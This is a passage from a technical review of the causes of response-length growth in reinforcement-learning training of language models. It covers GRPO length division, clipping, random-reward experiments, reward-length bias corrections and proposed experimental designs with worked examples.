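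The study's preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base offer some of the best evidence for reward-driven growth. Responses became shorter and test scores fell with 16 updates per batch, while responses grew steadily and scores did not fall with one. The second run stayed close to the exact gradient because it used a single update per batch, token aggregation and no KL penalty. But dividing by the standard deviation may have given extra weight to problems that need longer reasoning.

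Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, training on only the 8 shortest of 16 responses to each prompt. The model ended up writing longer responses than it did without this filter. They suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers, from which the model would otherwise have learned to write less.

### Length and accuracy on the same question

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Length mattered mainly on questions that the models solved 25% to 75% of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of correct answers and lower for much shorter or longer answers. Part of this peak comes from measuring length relative to each question's correct answers, which makes correct answers cluster around the middle while wrong ones can fall anywhere.

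Qwen3-1.7B was then trained with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length. Its responses became shorter, and its accuracy improved on questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, since unusually low scores tend to rise when measured again.

Under the same reward, Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter, then grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The reward penalized every extra token, so it probably didn't cause this growth. GRPO's division by response length could have contributed, though He and colleagues suspect that continued training damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

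Their proposed method splits the responses to each question into a shorter and a longer half. It rewards length only if the longer half is more accurate, and penalizes length if the shorter half is. With this method, Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens on average than the original model, which suggests that the shorter half was often more accurate. But as the example with the early mistake shows, the shorter half can be more accurate even when continuing would help.

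### How much of the length is useful?

Comparisons between training methods can make length look more useful than it is. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) compared how six methods changed response length and accuracy. Supervised training shortened responses by 7% and lowered accuracy by 1.46 points. GRPO lengthened them by 14% and raised accuracy by 2.12 points, and the paper's own method lengthened them by 60% and raised accuracy by 4.20 points. Across the six methods, the correlation between length and accuracy gain is 0.89. But the methods also differ in what they teach the model, so the extra length may accompany better reasoning without causing it.

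*Ring-Zero* allows a closer comparison because its final trillion-parameter model has three modes, which users select with an instruction. The table gives each mode's average token count and accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

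Switching from low to medium mode added 22 points on both AIME and HMMT. Switching from medium to high more than doubled the tokens used but added only 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT, the harder competition. The modes also differ in their training problems and token limits, so length may not explain the whole difference.

An earlier stage of the same project shows that training can make a model write far more than it needs to. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the developers collected the shortest correct response to each problem and had the model remove redundant passages. They then trained the original pretrained model on these shortened responses. The resulting model wrote much less than the model from the first round but scored higher on AIME 2026, with 88.1% accuracy compared with 84.2%.

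## How can an experiment tell the causes apart?

Several causes can lengthen responses in the same training run, so a record of rising length isn't enough to separate them. An experiment can isolate one suspected cause by comparing two runs that differ only in that cause. The effect of that cause is the difference in final length between the two runs, not the growth in either run.

This difference includes indirect effects. Suppose a new loss lengthens responses early in training, and the longer responses are correct more often. The reward will then lengthen them further, but all of the extra length still counts as an effect of the loss, because it would not have appeared without the new loss.

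### Five designs

| Design | Can identify | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward, keep the loss | How much length depends on the reward | The rewards differ only in how they treat length | Growth that occurs under both rewards |
| Change the loss, keep the reward | How much length depends on the loss | Updates of comparable size | Growth that occurs under both losses |
| Make the reward random | Drift from clipping, the KL penalty or noise | No part of the reward depends on the response | Effects that require a link between length and success |
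| Compare lengths within correct and within incorrect responses | The widening gap that length division predicts | Each class keeps the same mix of problems | Causes that lengthen both classes equally |
| Reverse the length order of preference pairs | How much DPO's growth depends on which response is longer | The two sets of pairs differ only in length order | Growth that occurs with either order |

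Singhal and colleagues changed the reward and kept the loss the same when they balanced their preference data. But changing only how a reward treats length is hard. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. If each earns a reward of 1, the prompt contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If every token also earns a tiny bonus, responses of different lengths get slightly different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. The run with the bonus is then also trained on prompts that have no effect in the run without it.

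Adding a length term can also change behavior unrelated to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports GRPO runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a learned reward model and three strengths of length penalty, including zero, with four seeds each. Mean length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty left accuracy and expressed confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

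Huang and colleagues changed only the loss, comparing three ways of averaging it with the same reward, clipping limits and learning rate. The accuracy ranking still depended on when they measured it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO-17k, token aggregation reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than length division (36.0% compared with 35.8%) but finished lower. The effect of a loss on length can also depend on the setup, since removing length division restrained growth in the Dr. GRPO experiments but lengthened responses in the LUSPO ones.

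Comparing lengths separately for correct and incorrect responses needs no second training run, but the makeup of each group changes as the model improves. Comparing responses problem by problem, with each problem given the same weight at every checkpoint, removes much of this difficulty but leaves out problems that the model always or never solves.

The same records can also be used to compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. *Cliff* describes GRPO as amplifying whatever relation between length and correctness already exists in the policy's own responses. If incorrect responses are longer on average and length still grows, the growth may have another cause. This isn't proof, because continuing after an early mistake can lead to a correct answer even when long responses fail more often overall.

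For DPO, Lu and colleagues compared pairs in which the preferred response was longer with pairs in which it was shorter, but the two sets also differed in other ways. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by writing a short and a long version of both the better and the worse response to each prompt. They would then train one model to prefer the long version of the better response to the short version of the worse one, and another model with the lengths reversed.

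Suppose answers grow by 120 tokens in the first model and shrink by 40 in the second. If reversing the length order has equal and opposite effects, that order accounts for half the difference between the models, or 80 tokens. The other 40 tokens of the first model's growth are common to both models and could come from the loss or from the content of the better responses, which may be easier to imitate at length.

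### A two-by-two example

Training with all four combinations of two rewards and two losses shows how much the reward and the loss each contribute to length growth and whether they reinforce each other. In this example with invented numbers, responses start at 600 tokens. One reward favors length, and the other is neutral, giving no credit for length itself. The table gives mean lengths at the end of training.

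| Reward | With length division | Without length division | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-favoring | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |
| Length-neutral | 760 | 640 | 120 |
| Effect of the reward | 240 | 210 | 30 (interaction) |

The length-favoring reward adds 240 tokens with length division and 210 without it. Length division adds 150 tokens under the length-favoring reward and 120 under the neutral one. Each effect is therefore 30 tokens larger when the other cause is present, and this difference is the interaction. With neither cause present, responses still grow from 600 to 640 tokens, a remainder of 40. The total growth of 400 tokens is the sum of 210 from the reward, 120 from length division, 30 from the interaction and the remaining 40.

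A researcher who did only the two runs with the length-favoring reward would find that the loss adds 150 tokens. They might then attribute the other 250 to the reward's bias toward length, although 40 of them would have appeared without that bias.

Growth that remains under the neutral reward may still be reward-driven, because longer answers may be right more often. Clipping, the KL penalty or the choice of rollouts could also cause it, and separating these takes further runs.

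The size of the interaction depends on whether effects are measured in tokens or percentages. The length-favoring reward lengthens responses by 32% with length division and 33% without it, so in percentages the interaction almost disappears. If both causes multiply length, they will seem to reinforce each other when their effects are measured in tokens, even if neither changes the other's percentage effect.

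An interaction is also harder to measure than the main effects. If final lengths vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 30 tokens, four seeds per combination give a standard error of 15 tokens for the average effect of the reward, but 30 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 15 tokens would take 16 seeds per combination, or 64 runs.

### What random rewards have shown

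Random rewards can reveal effects of the optimizer, as the first section explained. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty and set the reward for each response by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

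Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run code. Training with random rewards eventually raised that share to 95.6%. Answers with code were right more often, so increasing their share could raise accuracy even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct.

Without clipping, the average update under random rewards is zero, so Shao and colleagues suspect that clipping caused the change. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, clipping removes the gradient of a token that starts at 2% once it reaches 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. Clipping can therefore favor choices that the model already tends to make.

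One experiment removed clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging the mini-batches so that each batch of rollouts received only one update, or collecting fewer rollouts so that one update was again enough. Accuracy didn't reliably improve with any of these methods. But the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so the models may have had less opportunity to change. Deleting clipping from the loss didn't reduce the number of updates, and the results of those runs varied widely between seeds, with some reaching high accuracy.

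Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses, fell with clipping and rose without it.

They also found gains in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers earn a reward by chance. But their own formula implies that random rewards give correct answers no average advantage at any level of accuracy. Model strength can therefore explain how much the results fluctuate, but not a steady push toward correct answers.

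*Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. Each combination of checkpoint and responses had 16 runs. When trained on responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The starting model therefore affects the gain even when the responses and rewards are the same.

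Chance mattered just as much. When the later checkpoint instead trained on its own new responses, the average gain was 26.8 points, but most of it came from four of the eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A single random-reward run is therefore weak evidence of what an algorithm usually does.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, considers the cause of these gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. One possible cause is that the models had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random or wrong rewards lead Qwen models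 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This switch could change response length even if the loss favored no particular length.

These experiments focus on accuracy, code use and entropy, so they don't establish how random rewards affect length. If clipping favors likely choices, it could make the model more reliably stop where an answer naturally ends and continue everywhere else, so responses could become longer or shorter overall.

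Random updates can also increase the average response length without pushing it in either direction. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each position, and random training leaves its log-odds of stopping centered on the original value, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. A run one standard deviation below the center averages 824 tokens, and a run one standard deviation above it averages 304. The mean across all runs is about 566 tokens, but the median is still 500. Reporting the median across seeds would help distinguish this effect from a steady push.

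A useful variant would shuffle the real rewards among the responses to each prompt. Each group would keep its number of successes, so the advantages would be as large as in normal training, but they would no longer depend on length. The shuffle has to include every part of the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, random noise affected the reward for correct code but not the penalty for omitting code, so an incentive to finish remained. Median length fell similarly with and without noise, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that noise had no effect on length.

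Even a perfect random-reward experiment can't rule out length division as a cause, because the effect of length division depends on a relation between length and success, which random rewards remove.

### Step size and other confounders

Changing the loss normalization changes the size of the update as well as the relative weights of responses. Dividing the loss by 1,000 instead of 100 makes every gradient ten times smaller. If the run with smaller updates produces shorter responses, it may just have trained less.

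Schwab corrected for differences in update size in simulations by multiplying each method's updates by a constant, so that all methods started with an average update of the same size. The multiplier was 1.03 for the undivided loss, 6.17 for length division, and 93 for dividing by the average length. As a check, Schwab gave every path the same length. Length division should then change only the size of the update, and the corrected learning curves did coincide.

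AdamW removes most of the effect of scaling the gradients by a constant factor, but not by a factor that changes during training. When the loss is divided by response length, gradients tend to shrink relative to those of an undivided loss as responses grow. Changing the normalization can also alter the balance between the reward and a KL penalty if it affects only one of them.

Matching the initial update size doesn't determine which learning rate makes the comparison fair. Schwab compared the two losses by their mean reward over all of training. At half the standard learning rate, the length-divided loss scored 0.014 lower than the undivided loss. It scored 0.002 higher at the standard rate and 0.007 higher at twice the standard rate. A comparison at only one learning rate could therefore have favored either loss, depending on the rate.

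Two runs may not have made equal progress after the same number of steps. One may reach an accuracy in 100 steps that the other needs 300 to reach. Comparing response lengths at equal accuracy can hide part of the loss's effect on length, because the loss also affects accuracy. It is better to show length and accuracy over the whole of training.

Token limits can distort the result further. *CodeReasoner* (2025), a study of predicting what programs do, reports that responses became shorter under GRPO as the share that exceeded the limit fell to 5%, and attributes the shortening to the limit. If a limit held the longest runs in the two-by-two example to an average of 880 tokens instead of 1,000, the reward effect with length division would fall from 240 to 120. The interaction would change from +30 to −90, even though the reward and the loss stayed the same.

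Filtering out easy prompts can make training responses longer while answers to test problems get shorter, as happened in the runs by Nan and colleagues. The experiment should therefore measure length on a fixed set of prompts not used in training, with the same sampling settings and high token limit for every run. Training prompts should also come in the same order in every run, although the responses will soon differ.

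### Measuring the effect of a single update

Over a training run, each change in the policy affects the next batch of responses. Schwab avoids this feedback by asking whether a small step from the current policy along the length-divided update would raise expected reward.

Let S be the gradient of a response's log-probability, R its reward and T its length. The method takes three independently sampled responses i, j and k, and computes

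Rᵢ × (Rⱼ − Rₖ) × (1/Tⱼ) × (Sᵢ · Sⱼ)

It then averages the result over all such triples. It uses response i to estimate the exact gradient of expected reward, and response j to estimate the length-divided update, with the reward of response k as the baseline. The dot product Sᵢ · Sⱼ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A sufficiently small step along the length-divided update would raise the expected reward if the average is positive and lower it if the average is negative.

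The three responses must be different, because if i and j were the same, the dot product would be the squared size of a gradient, which is never negative, and the update would look better than it is. In Schwab's earlier example, where dividing by length lowers success, a simpler estimate that reuses the same responses gives the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49.

The three-response estimate is right on average but noisy. In the same example, it has the correct sign 75% of the time with 32 responses and 95% of the time with 512, compared with 61% and 94% for the simpler estimate. Schwab also derives a confidence interval that is guaranteed to hold, but with 512 responses its margin is 0.304, about a thousand times the size of the effect.

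The calculation can use running sums instead of going through every triple, but it requires a separate gradient for each response, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The responses must also come from the current policy, and the result doesn't describe the steps of an optimizer with momentum.

Schwab's estimator can be adapted to measure length instead of reward by replacing Rᵢ with Tᵢ. The first gradient then becomes the gradient of mean length, and the same proof of unbiasedness applies. A positive average would mean that the update lengthens responses. Computing the estimator with and without the factor 1/Tⱼ on the same responses would compare the two losses at one point in training. It is unknown whether a practical number of responses would be enough.

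### Why a fixed set of responses can't show that a bias is gone

The two-by-two example assumes a length-neutral reward. Researchers often check this assumption on a fixed set of responses, for instance by measuring the correlation between reward and length. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such check can show that a correction has worked, even if the true quality of every response is known.

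The trained policy depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so it matters which features occur together in the reference model's responses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corrected reward gives no credit for length but adds 0.05 for each example in an answer. In the fixed test set, length and the number of examples are unrelated, so the reward passes the check. If both are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β changes mean length by

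reward per example × covariance of length and examples / β

Suppose answer length has a standard deviation of 30 tokens, the number of examples has a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.04. If the correlation between them is 0.5, their covariance is 15 and answers grow by about 19 tokens. If the correlation is −0.5, answers shrink by about 19 tokens, even though the reward and its score on the test set are the same.

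The proof constructs four cases of this kind that differ only in the reference model. The scores on the fixed responses are identical in all four. After training, however, one policy improves without acquiring a new bias, another improves but acquires a different bias, a third replaces one bias with another without improving, and the last gets worse because the correction went too far.

The paper also tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and removes that trend. On AlpacaEval, the size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts, averaged over five reward models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five favored longer answers. A reward can therefore appear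 neutral overall while still pushing length in opposite directions on different tasks.

A second proof shows that it would be enough to optimize one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then measure true quality and every unwanted feature of interest in both policies' responses. The paper surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training, none of which reported all of this evidence. Even with all of it, researchers can't rule out a shift to a feature they didn't measure.

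### The smallest design that supports a causal claim

Two sets of runs are enough to show that one change lengthens responses in a particular setup. Measuring how much of the growth comes from a reward's preference for length and how much comes from length division requires all four combinations from the two-by-two example. With four seeds each, that makes 16 runs, which should reveal large main effects but probably not a small interaction.

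All runs should start from the same base model and use the same prompts in the same order. Making one update per batch and omitting the KL penalty removes two other possible causes. All runs should also treat the standard deviation the same way, and the token limit should be high enough that few responses reach it. Researchers should match the initial update sizes of the two losses and repeat the comparison at another learning rate.

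The researchers should measure response length on a fixed set of new prompts throughout training, and compare the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to each problem. They should also check again, using responses from the trained policies, that the neutral reward doesn't favor longer or shorter responses, because testing it only on the starting model's responses can't show that it stayed neutral.

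Runs with shuffled rewards under both losses would help explain any remaining growth. If responses still grow under the neutral reward but not under shuffled ones, the likely cause is a relation between length and success. Repeating the experiment on a base model from another family would show whether the result holds there too.
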